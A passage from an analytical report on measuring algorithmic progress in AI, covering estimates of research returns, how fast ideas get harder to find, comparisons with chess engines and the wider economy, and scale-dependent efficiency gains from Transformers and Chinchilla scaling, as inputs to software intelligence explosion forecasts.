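| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Whole process, inferred from time horizons | 3.5-fold |
| Ho, 2026 | Whole process | 10-fold |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 16- to 60-fold |

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ partly because they cover different things. Much recent improvement has come after pretraining, from reinforcement learning and better data, and measures of how well older models predict text miss it. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. If he is right, a lab that buys better training examples will seem to have discovered better algorithms, and counts of researchers will leave out the contractors who wrote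 those examples.

Catch-up progress should also be faster because companies behind the frontier can train on the output of stronger models, one of several ways to save on research that Denain and Wu list. They mention Anthropic's claim that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude models for this purpose. A small model trained this way may need very little compute, but the large model it learned from took a great deal to train. Counting only the small model's compute attributes the whole reduction to better methods.

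Catch-up progress still can't be ignored, because the usual definition of A holds performance fixed and so measures catch-up. That measure matches progress at the frontier only if new methods help small and large training runs equally.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates how fast AI labour gets cheaper, mainly from the price of using open models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. After adjusting for better hardware, the compute needed to run a model at that score fell 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8. The paper combines this with three estimates based on training, one of them for image recognition, to get 2.5-fold a year. In its simulations, knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together.

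The estimate of algorithmic progress must cover the same work as the measure of research inputs. Ho and colleagues' estimate excludes gains made after pretraining, but a lab's headcount includes the people who work on them, so comparing the two understates research productivity. Comparing the tenfold estimate with the same headcount overstates it if purchased data produced much of the gain. The periods should also match, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that it compares staff growth since late 2022 with price declines between April 2024 and November 2025. If effort grows threefold a year, raising the estimate of annual progress from threefold to tenfold roughly doubles the implied returns to research, from 1 to 2.1.

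## Estimating how fast ideas get harder to find in machine learning

On a steady growth path, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives the returns to research (r), but not β, which sets how fast ideas get harder to find. Most central estimates of r for machine learning fall between 0.9 and 1.9, and nearly all the ranges around them include 1.

### Why steady growth hides λ and β

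In logarithms, Jones's equation becomes a straight-line relationship:

ln g_A = ln δ + λ ln R − β ln A

A regression on several years of efficiency and effort data can't separate λ from β if both series grow at steady rates. λ measures how much faster efficiency grows when effort is higher, and β measures how much slower it grows when the stock of ideas is larger. On a steady path, ln R and ln A both rise in straight lines, so every year with more effort also has a larger stock of ideas.

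*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives a rule of thumb for how much this matters. If the correlation between the two logarithms is c, then n observations are worth only about n(1 − c²) for estimating λ and β separately. For the American economy between 1948 and 2014, c is 0.974, so 67 yearly figures are worth about three. If a lab had 12 yearly figures and a correlation of 0.99, they would be worth about a quarter of one observation. Even with perfect data, solving for the equation's three unknowns (δ, λ and β) takes at least four measurements of A.

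Estimating λ and β separately requires data from a period when the growth rate of effort changed. Suppose three labs each have an r of 1 but different values of λ and β, and each triples its effort every year. Their efficiency also triples every year, so their histories look identical until they stop increasing their effort.

| Years after effort stops growing | Total growth of A, λ = β = 0.2 | Total growth of A, λ = β = 0.6 | Total growth of A, λ = β = 1 |
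|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 2.3-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 2 | 6.2-fold | 4.1-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 3 | 12.6-fold | 6.2-fold | 4.3-fold |

The speed at which progress fades after the freeze gives β, and multiplying β by the known r gives λ. A sudden increase in effort would give λ directly. If the labs doubled their effort overnight, their efficiency would immediately grow 15%, 52% or 100% faster, depending on λ.

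Real data are much noisier than this. After one year, the gap among the three labs is only 2.1-fold against 2.7-fold, while the 95% range for yearly pretraining progress is 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold. To stand out from the noise, the break would have to be large or last several years. OpenAI's 100-fold rise in the share of its research compute going to coding inference may be such a break, but only OpenAI has the data needed to use it. Cunningham and colleagues leave measuring returns away from the steady path to future work.

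### What a better record shows

Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has the kind of record that machine learning lacks, because its contributors publish their test results. Erdil and colleagues measured its efficiency by converting each gain in playing strength into the speed-up that would have produced it, which gave 255 measurements over about a decade. They measured research effort by counting the tests that contributors ran each day on the project's shared testing platform. Effort and efficiency moved together much less closely than in the American data.

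They fitted Jones's equation with a random element that allows for sudden jumps, because Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. The estimates, with standard errors in brackets, were λ = 0.39 (0.08), β = 0.48 (0.07) and r = 0.83 (0.15), which puts φ at about 0.5. Past improvements therefore helped contributors find new ones, but not enough to sustain the growth rate without more testing.

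The simple ratio would have greatly overestimated r. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The time progress takes to settle at its steady rate may explain the gap. The half-life of this process, ln 2 / (λ g_R), is about eight years with these values, so Stockfish spent most of its recorded history approaching its steady path. Its early contributors had plenty of easy gains to find, and efficiency grew far faster than the 19% a year that the fitted r implies in the long run.

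The chess estimate also has problems. Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80% of the data and tested it on the rest, where it predicted only slightly better than a model in which testing has no effect (λ = 0). They chose the 80% cut-off so that the 2020 leap would fall in the data used for fitting. Contributors may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case some of the apparent effect of testing on progress is reverse causation.

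AI labs increase their effort much faster than the Stockfish project did, so their rate of software progress should settle sooner and the simple ratio should be less misleading. The ratio could still be far off if λ is small, and λ can't be estimated from the ratio alone.

### Estimates from whole research fields

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, collect Epoch AI's estimates of r for several kinds of software. The one they consider most relevant is for image recognition, where the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. When Epoch AI measures effort by the number of researchers in the field, its median estimate of r is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4.

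Estimates of the rate of progress differ even in this well-studied field. Eth and Davidson also cite an OpenAI analysis in which the compute needed to train image-recognition systems to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving only every 16 months. Assuming the same growth in researchers, this slower rate would lower r from 1.4 to about 0.8.

Epoch AI's other central estimates are 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for allocating resources) and 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle. The reinforcement learning estimate is based on how much training data a system needs, not how much compute. Eth and Davidson give these estimates less weight than the one for image recognition because the problems are further from frontier AI. Such fields also tend to have few data points. Erdil and colleagues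 recommend Bayesian methods for them, which combine the data with assumptions about plausible values and depend more on those assumptions when there is less data.

For language models, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists Ho and Whitfill's (2025) estimate of 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. They measured effort by the number of published papers on language processing, which misses work in neighbouring fields. For example, modern language models use residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network, but researchers developed these for computer vision. Counting papers also leaves out experiment compute.

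### Estimates from AI companies

Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI give a lower r. Its staff grew at a continuous rate of about 0.85 a year and its compute spending at about 1.3, and they estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. They take efficiency to have grown at about 1.1 a year, or threefold. Counting only researchers gives

r = 1.1 / 0.85 = 1.3

and counting compute as well gives

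r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.95

The researcher-only figure is higher because it treats progress made possible by extra experiments as the result of researchers' work. The share of spending that goes to compute has much less effect, and r stays between 0.93 and 0.99 for any share between 59% and 75%.

Even an r of 0.95 may be too high, because the compute figure measures only growth in spending, and each dollar bought more compute every year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that hardware delivers about 1.3 times as much compute per dollar each year. Accounting for this lowers r to about 0.83.

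Cunningham and colleagues get an r of exactly 1 by dividing one threefold growth rate by another. They consider the steady path a reasonable benchmark for the past because algorithmic progress has been smooth, but they don't expect it to hold if AI speeds up its own development. They give no range for r, but varying only the rate of efficiency growth, over its published range of 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold a year, would give values from about 0.5 to 1.7.

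*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates r at 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52, by dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by staff growth of 0.86. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates. One of these, for the part of pretraining progress that doesn't depend on the size of the training run, gets a sixth of the weight and is only 0.09 a year, about a tenth the size of the other three. Dropping it would raise r to about 1.26.

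The measure of effort used in the denominator matters more. With experiment compute included, effort grows at 1.15 a year and r falls to 0.8. If effort means research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector, which grew only 23% a year, r is above 4. The published range allows for the 1.15 rate but not the sector-wide one. The right measure depends on how much labs learn from one another.

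The table lists the main estimates. Its last column shows how much research each doubling of efficiency takes compared with the previous doubling, assuming steady growth.

| Software | Measure of effort | r | Range | Research for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, from Eth and Davidson | Researchers in the field | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 1.6 times |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | Published papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.4 times |
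| Language models, from Ho and Whitfill's growth rates | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.95 | none given | 2.1 times |
| Language models, Cunningham and colleagues | Labs' staff and compute | 1 | none given | 2 times |
| Mixed, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Labs' staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 1.9 times |
| Chess, Erdil and colleagues | Tests run | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 2.3 times |

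The estimates near 1 share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Cunningham and colleagues base their numerator on the estimate that the compute needed for pretraining halves every 8.4 months. The same estimate makes up a sixth of the numerator behind the 1.07, and Ho and Whitfill's efficiency growth is close to it. The 1.07 also uses the nine-month halving time for image recognition. An error in either figure would therefore move several estimates in the same direction, and averaging them wouldn't remove it.

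### Comparison with the wider economy

Returns to research look much lower in the economy as a whole. Between 1948 and 2014, American productivity grew 1.41% a year and research effort grew 5.15%, a ratio of 0.27. Erdil and colleagues fitted a stochastic model and got an r of about 0.25, close to the 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues. At 0.25, each doubling of productivity takes 16 times as much research as the one before.

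Part of this gap arises because A measures different things. Productivity is output per unit of input across an economy, while algorithmic efficiency is a multiplier on compute. The slope that Whitfill and colleagues found in the Llama and Qwen models implies that ten times the training compute makes an AI system's time horizon only about 2.8 times as long. If A measured time horizon instead of efficiency, an r of 1 would become about 0.45. So comparing r across fields is useful only if A measures roughly the same thing in each.

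λ doesn't have this problem, since it stays the same if A changes units in this way. The American data reveal almost nothing about it, however. Erdil and colleagues' best estimate is 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, and they could not reject the possibility that λ is zero. They conclude that the data alone are only weak evidence that research spending, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, affected productivity at all. Most economists would accept that it did for other reasons, but the size of β then depends on which λ they choose. The β of about 3 for the American economy assumes that λ is 1. If λ were 0.4, as in chess, the same r of 0.32 would put β at 1.25.

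Erdil and colleagues also describe two meta-analyses, which combine many earlier estimates. Sequeira and Neves (2020) found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs, which means λ is well below 1. Neves and Sequeira (2018) found only weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas, which means β is small. The chess estimates fit both findings reasonably well. The underlying studies measure ideas in different ways, often by counting patents, so they are better evidence that λ is below 1 than that it has any particular value in machine learning.

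### What the ratio implies about past ideas

Since β is λ/r, the spillover parameter is φ = 1 − λ/r. An estimate of r therefore gives φ for any assumed value of λ. The table uses the central estimate of r and the two ends of its range from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

| Assumed λ | φ if r = 0.45 | φ if r = 1.07 | φ if r = 2.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
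| 0.6 | −0.33 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.84 |

If λ is at most 1, any r above 1 makes φ positive. φ is negative only if r is low and λ is fairly high. The meta-analyses suggest that λ is well below 1, which is evidence that past ideas help machine-learning researchers more than they hinder them. This evidence is weak because nobody has measured λ at an AI lab, and it could exceed 1.

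The lower φ is, the faster progress slows at constant effort. If efficiency rises tenfold while effort stays constant, the growth rate falls by a factor of 10^β, which is 3 with the β from chess and 10 if φ is zero.

### Reasons for past ideas to help

Researchers today start with software libraries, published results and trained models that their predecessors lacked, and more efficient training can reduce the compute their experiments need. AI systems also help directly. Eth and Davidson mention researchers using language models to summarise papers and generate training data, and several researchers told them that GitHub's Copilot, an early coding assistant, had roughly doubled their programming productivity.

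AI help with coding is easy to count twice, so a model that already treats it as research labour must leave it out of φ. Where it is counted hardly matters for estimates based on data up to 2023, but could change φ substantially for 2026.

A lab whose effort stayed constant while its efficiency rose tenfold would support this view if its growth rate fell by less than a factor of ten. Since no lab holds its effort constant, researchers would have to adjust for rising effort, which again requires a value for λ. A cheaper test would give similar teams the same chips and the same problem, and let only some use recent tools and results. If those teams found more improvements, past work would be helping. The test would miss any depletion of easy ideas, because both groups would have the same ideas left to find.

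### Reasons for past ideas to use up the easy gains

Some improvements can be made only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data scraped from the web, and of correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on.

Other software improvements have a low upper limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a low-level program that performs a chip's calculations. If a kernel runs at 50% of the chip's maximum speed, research can at most double its efficiency. They suggest that filtering pretraining data may likewise give a one-time boost.

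Improvements can also overlap or be limited by other parts of a training run. Suppose a run spends half its compute on each of two processes. Making one of them ten times as efficient makes the whole run only 1.8 times as efficient, and making it a hundred times as efficient raises this to 1.98. After that, only progress on the other process helps much. Cunningham and colleagues use this case to show how AI that is good at one kind of optimisation could cause a short burst of progress that then stalls.

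The wider history of algorithms offers some support. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of many classes of algorithm over several decades. Nearly half had barely improved on problems with very large datasets, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency every year or faster, on average. Some of the stagnant classes may have reached their mathematical limits, and others may have attracted little research.

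Researchers could measure how much improvements overlap by retraining a model with each one added separately and then with all of them together. If five methods each save 30% of the compute and don't overlap, together they should cut it to 17% of the original. A much smaller saving would mean that the methods remove some of the same waste. Researchers could also track how much work each equal gain takes within one narrow area, such as kernels, where they can calculate the best possible performance. If the work rose rapidly, that would be good evidence that ideas in that area were running out, but it wouldn't show that they were running out across the whole field.

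### New paradigms

A new approach can make further gains easy, as a neural network did for the chess program Stockfish in 2020, after years of gradual improvement with hand-written rules for evaluating positions. The comparable change in language models is the shift of effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning and other post-training work. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single innovations of this kind often improved performance in a particular area by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and occasionally by as much as a hundredfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers are only beginning to learn how to build good environments for reinforcement learning.

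If new approaches arrive regularly, a long enough record includes their effect as a higher φ, but if they are rare, the estimate depends heavily on whether the record happens to contain one. Jones's equation with a constant φ cannot represent a sudden replenishment of ideas, so Erdil and colleagues had to add random jumps to fit the chess data.

The clearest sign that new approaches replenish the pool of ideas would be growth that speeds up with no increase in effort when one arrives, then slows as researchers use up its easy gains. Several such cycles would be strong evidence, but a single acceleration is ambiguous. Around 2025 and 2026, labs scaled up reinforcement learning while their researchers began using coding agents heavily, so faster progress could come from a new pool of ideas or from a large increase in research effort that nobody outside the labs can measure. An estimate would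 overstate φ if it attributed all of the faster progress to new ideas, and λ if it attributed all of it to effort.

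## Checking whether efficiency gains depend on training scale

The estimates of r for machine learning treat a better training method as a fixed multiplier on compute, so a method that halves the compute for a small training run should also halve it for a large one. If some methods help large runs more, part of the measured progress comes from the growth of training runs, and a lab with a fixed amount of compute would not have made that progress. Experiments on small language models suggest that most of the measured progress in pretraining up to 2023 depended on this growth, but that conclusion relies on extrapolating far beyond the sizes tested.

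### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the compute an older method needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the compute the new method needs to reach it. If the old method needs 300 units of compute and the new one needs 100, the gain is 3.

An efficiency gain is scale-independent if it is the same for every size of training run, and scale-dependent if it changes with size. In the invented example below, method X doubles efficiency at every size. Method Y doubles efficiency for the smallest run, and its gain doubles each time the run grows tenfold.

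| Compute used by the new method | Gain from X | Old-method compute that matches X | Gain from Y | Old-method compute that matches Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 4 | 40 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 8 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 16 | 16,000 |

Suppose a lab adopts Y once and then makes its training runs ten times larger every year. Its measured efficiency relative to the old method will double every year, although nobody has had a new idea since the first year. If the lab stops enlarging its runs, the measured progress stops too. A researcher who tested X and Y only in the smallest run would think they were equally good.

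### What the best-known estimate contains

Several estimates of r use the 8.4-month halving time from Ho and colleagues, which amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The estimate doesn't identify which methods produced the gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by testing the methods directly. The FutureTech group at MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, led these experiments, and CSAIL also lists the group among the makers of the 22,000-fold estimate.

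Gundlach and colleagues started with ablation experiments on a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The model had 3.6 million parameters. To see how much each component contributed, they replaced one at a time with an alternative, retrained the model, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same score.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
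| Rescaling the numbers inside the network before each attention step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| The AdamW optimiser, which adjusts the model's parameters, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| A newer way to encode the order of words (rotary encoding) | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of rescaling (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| A different schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

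None of these reaches a factor of two. The older models in the comparison are LSTMs, which read text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. Even including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, all the tested changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain at the smallest scale, about 10^15 operations. Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other papers for improvements they couldn't test well: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into units. Multiplying these by the 7.9-fold gain gives about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

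### Why separate gains do not multiply

To measure how much improvements overlap, Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer that undid four changes made since 2017 and compared it with the modern version. The four separate gains multiply to 3.55-fold, but the measured difference was 1.33-fold. From an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but the measured difference was 7.9-fold.

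They attribute this to the components of a model suiting one another. They compare it to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, which might run far worse than the original Model T because nothing else in it fits that engine. Someone who tested every old part this way would overstate how much each new part contributed. The Retro Transformer does better than expected because its old parts match.

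The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33 comes from curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to models of many sizes. When they compare individual training runs instead, the modern Transformer is 2.7 times as efficient as the Retro one, which is much closer to 3.55. Either way, the combined saving from a list of published improvements is probably smaller than the product of the savings claimed for each.

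### Two changes that grow with scale

Next, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, to see whether the gap between them depended on compute. They scored each model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and fitted

loss − 1.9 = a T^(−α)

where T is training compute, a is a constant and 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α measures how much a model gains from more compute. It came out at 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for Retro Transformers and 0.093 for modern ones.

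To convert these exponents into a compute-equivalent gain, suppose an LSTM with compute C matches a Retro Transformer with compute T. Then C^0.067 is proportional to T^0.089, so C is proportional to T^(0.089/0.067), or T^1.33, and the gain, C/T, is proportional to T^0.33. Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute roughly doubles its advantage, much like method Y. The modern Transformer's measured advantage was 7.9-fold for an easy target and 29-fold for a harder one. At 2017 compute levels, the fitted curves give a 77-fold advantage, not far from the 60-fold that Ho and colleagues attribute to the switch.

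The Retro and modern Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the efficiency gain from the changes between them depends little on training scale, as with method X. The choice of optimiser also made little difference to the exponent.

The second scale-dependent change corrected a 2020 recipe by Kaplan and colleagues for dividing extra compute between a larger model and more training text. With 100 times the compute, a developer following that recipe would make the model about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow about equally, roughly tenfold each in this case, a rule researchers call Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from switching to Chinchilla scaling. It gives about 1.2-fold at 10^20 operations, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 (their figure for a notable model in 2023) and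 18-fold at 10^24. They note that nobody knows which recipe many developers followed, so these figures apply to a developer who had followed Kaplan's.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the correction took so long because the mistake made little difference until training runs became huge, and because finding it took many expensive runs. If other good methods also look unremarkable in small tests, researchers need tests near the frontier to recognise them, as the equation with frontier-sized experiments assumes. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods may make small models worse and large ones better.

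Extrapolated to 2023, the measured gains add up as follows. Because gains multiply, the last column converts them into doublings, which can be added.

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 compute | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer that follows Kaplan's recipe | 352 | 8.5 |
| Correction to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Scale-independent improvements, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 1.4 |
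| Total explained | 3,360 | 11.7 |
| Estimate by Ho and colleagues | 22,000 | 14.4 |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the explained doublings, but just over 70% of the doublings in the original estimate, because a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenization, many small innovations or an error in the fitted exponents could explain the rest.

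These figures have changed between versions of the paper. MIT FutureTech's summary of the first version attributed 91% of the gain at 2025 compute levels to the two changes. In the ICML 2026 abstract, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 6,930-fold gain, about twice the current total, and attribute close to 90% of the doublings to scale-dependent changes. So the share has been stable, but the total is sensitive to details of the fit.

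### Progress with compute held constant

An equation for a software intelligence explosion needs the rate of progress at a fixed amount of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the earlier figures to compare efficiency gains with growing and fixed training compute. With training compute growing as it actually did from 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold relative to an LSTM. (This is close to 22,000 only by coincidence, since the two figures cover different years.) If every training run had been held at 10^18 operations, the gain over the same period would have been about 155-fold.

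A 21,400-fold gain over eight years is a doubling every 7 months, and a 155-fold gain is a doubling every 13 months. So about half the apparent speed came from larger training runs. At 10^18 operations, the curves in the latest version of the paper give a gain of roughly 160-fold, so the revision hardly affects this comparison.

Even the slower rate overstates recent progress, because one change, the switch to Transformers, accounts for nearly all of the 155-fold gain. The scale-independent improvements that Gundlach and colleagues count add about 2.6-fold between 2017 and 2023, or about one doubling every four years. That figure excludes better data, which they consider too uncertain to include.

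The 13-month figure also applies only to 10^18 operations. At a larger fixed training size, Transformers have a bigger advantage over LSTMs, so measured progress over the same eight years would be faster.

### Mixture of experts, data filtering and reinforcement learning

The largest improvement that Gundlach and colleagues treat as scale-independent is the mixture-of-experts design. It splits part of a network into many "experts" and uses only a few of them for each word, so a large model can run with far fewer calculations. They give it a constant 2-fold gain, based on earlier comparisons. Forethought cites two studies of how such models scale, one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The estimates are far apart, and the larger one is for the smaller amount of compute, but in both studies the gain keeps rising with compute.

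A commenter on the *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which announced the paper on LessWrong, explains why older comparisons may have missed this. By the commenter's reading of a January 2025 study, a mixture-of-experts model that uses one-eighth of its experts at a time has a 3-fold gain, and one that uses a thirty-second has a 6-fold gain, but they need three and six times as much training text per active parameter as an ordinary Transformer. A study that gives both designs the same amount of text per active parameter trains the mixture-of-experts model on too little text and therefore reports a small advantage.

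Replacing the 2-fold gain with a 7-fold gain at 2023 compute would raise the explained total to about 11,800-fold. That would leave less than a factor of two unexplained and make nearly all of the explained progress depend on scale. But this assumes that developers already had the better recipes in 2023. The latest version of the paper accepts that newer ways of scaling these models may be scale-dependent, but places them outside the period it covers.

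Data filtering may instead help small models more than large ones. A model trained with little compute sees only a small sample of the data, so it benefits when low-quality text is removed. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* as evidence that this benefit shrinks as compute grows, until the best policy is not to filter at all. The compute-equivalent gain would then fall from above 1 to below 1, and a lab that chose a filter based on small experiments would make its largest models worse.

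Other evidence on data is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues ran no data experiments, but they cite theoretical work in which selecting the right data improves the exponent itself, which would make data selection more valuable at larger scales. They also cite a large comparison of web datasets, in which most of the older ones were within a factor of three of one another at 10^20 to 10^22 operations.

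There is the least evidence on reinforcement learning after pretraining, although this stage has probably produced the largest recent gains. Forethought knows of no measurement of how the compute-equivalent gain from this stage changes with scale, but there are reasons to expect it to grow. A model has to succeed sometimes before the method can work, and several studies have found that small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. This fits the earlier example of training on human feedback, which one researcher thought might help only models as large as GPT-3. Forethought's author would be surprised if reinforcement learning were not somewhat scale-dependent, but calls the evidence only suggestive.

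A clean experiment on reinforcement learning would be hard to design because it comes at the end of a long training process, so its results depend on every earlier choice. Its main value is probably that it improves models on tasks unlike those they practised, and there is no agreed way to measure this. The closest available measure is an estimate, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, that moving from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. However, this is a single estimate for one period, and reasoning models also cost more to run.

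### How much progress fits the efficiency measure

Byrnes sorts algorithmic progress in language models into five kinds, and only some of them fit a compute-equivalent gain.

The first is better core learning methods, such as network designs and optimisers. Excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he estimates that these have brought about a tenfold gain since 2018, or 30% a year. The second is a set of methods that let models handle long documents, which he considers important but can't quantify. The third is optimisation for particular chips and model sizes, which takes constant work but can only yield limited gains. The fourth is better data, including examples written by paid experts and text generated by stronger models. The fifth is changes that give models new abilities, such as training on human feedback and long reasoning before an answer.

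Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models, and he raised the first figure from 3–5-fold to tenfold after criticism. One commenter listed 15 innovations in recent models from DeepSeek and Moonshot (the developer of Kimi K2) that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. The commenter estimated that one of them, an optimiser called Muon, gives a gain of about 2-fold. A member of the paper's team replied that these innovations matter but came after the period the team set out to explain.

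Byrnes also points out a way to count the same progress twice. Suppose a lab runs its chips at 60% of their maximum speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40% until engineers restore it to 60%. The lab may record this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but its training compute has also grown in full proportion to the number of chips. Multiplying the two gains together counts the engineers' work twice. Byrnes suspects that this double counting inflates the 2025 estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, of about fourfold progress a year.

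He checks his account against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold fall in seven years. He suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, optimisation 2.5 and better data 8. The total is measured, but the split is his guess. If the split is roughly right, better data contributed more than better learning methods.

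Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold fall in the compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text, which is harder to reconcile with slow progress at small scale. Neither the switch from LSTMs to Transformers nor larger training runs can explain the fall, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer and the newer runs use far less compute than the original did. Much of the gain may have come after 2023, when Gundlach and colleagues' analysis ends, or from correcting inefficiencies in the original GPT-2 run. Until someone separates the causes of the fall, it is a good reason to doubt that fixed-scale progress is as slow as 2.6-fold in six years.

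### The limits of the evidence

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight chips, at around 10^16 to 10^17 operations. Their estimate for 2023 extends the fitted curves to about 100,000 times as much compute. The statistical error in the exponents, at most 0.001, covers only the noise around the fitted lines. If the true difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents were 25% smaller or larger, and the fit still matched the measured loss at 10^16 operations, the total gain would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The upper end exceeds the 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain. In their checks, scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain across this range.

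The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers and hardly any time scaling LSTMs. When Gundlach and colleagues removed dropout, a recommended setting that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, their LSTM's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. If better settings exist for larger LSTMs, the true exponents are closer together than estimated and the Transformer's advantage grows more slowly with scale. Small experiments could also understate how much efficiency gains depend on scale, by missing gains from other methods that appear only in larger models.

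Other work also supports some scale dependence. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) had already divided advances into those that depend on compute and those that don't. It found that compute-independent advances brought measurable gains in small models, while the benefits of compute-dependent ones emerged as compute grew. Its conclusion is more hopeful for labs with few chips, since methods that help at any scale could still bring them progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that much of the measured gain might come from scaling up a handful of scale-dependent changes. It adds that relaxing the statistical assumptions behind existing estimates could shift some of them by close to a factor of ten.

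Pretraining loss is also a narrow measure. It captures how well a model predicts text, and the relation between that and useful work may change. Some of the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested hardly reduce the compute a model needs but make training more stable, so fewer runs fail. Other methods finish the same calculations in less time. Both kinds of improvement are worth a lot to a lab that pays for its chips by the hour, but compute-equivalent gains don't include them.

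When efficiency gains depend on scale, the growth of A depends on the reference method, and better data can't solve this problem. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Compared with an LSTM, the series' efficiency grows about 63% a year. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, and with their constant 2-fold gain for mixture of experts, its efficiency doesn't grow at all. Both calculations are correct. To measure what its researchers achieved this year, a lab has to compare its new method with last year's, using the same amount of compute for both.

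## Changing the equation when gains depend on scale

Jones's equation describes how A grows, but most people want to forecast what AI systems can do. That takes a second equation, and the usual choice is

C = A × T

where C is an index of AI capability. *GATE* tracks this product, effective compute, because one number then covers better algorithms as well as more hardware. If a method's advantage grows with the size of the training run, A and T no longer combine this simply, and estimates of λ/β change too.

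### A ceiling set by training compute

Researchers calculate A as C/T, so it is a residual that contains everything the equation leaves out. That includes any extra gain from an old method that comes from the lab using larger training runs.

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. Better algorithms raise capability only while the lab has enough training compute to make use of them. Once A exceeds T, capability equals T² and further algorithmic progress adds nothing.

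Suppose, in invented units, that a lab holds T at 1,000 while its researchers raise A a thousandfold.

| A | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
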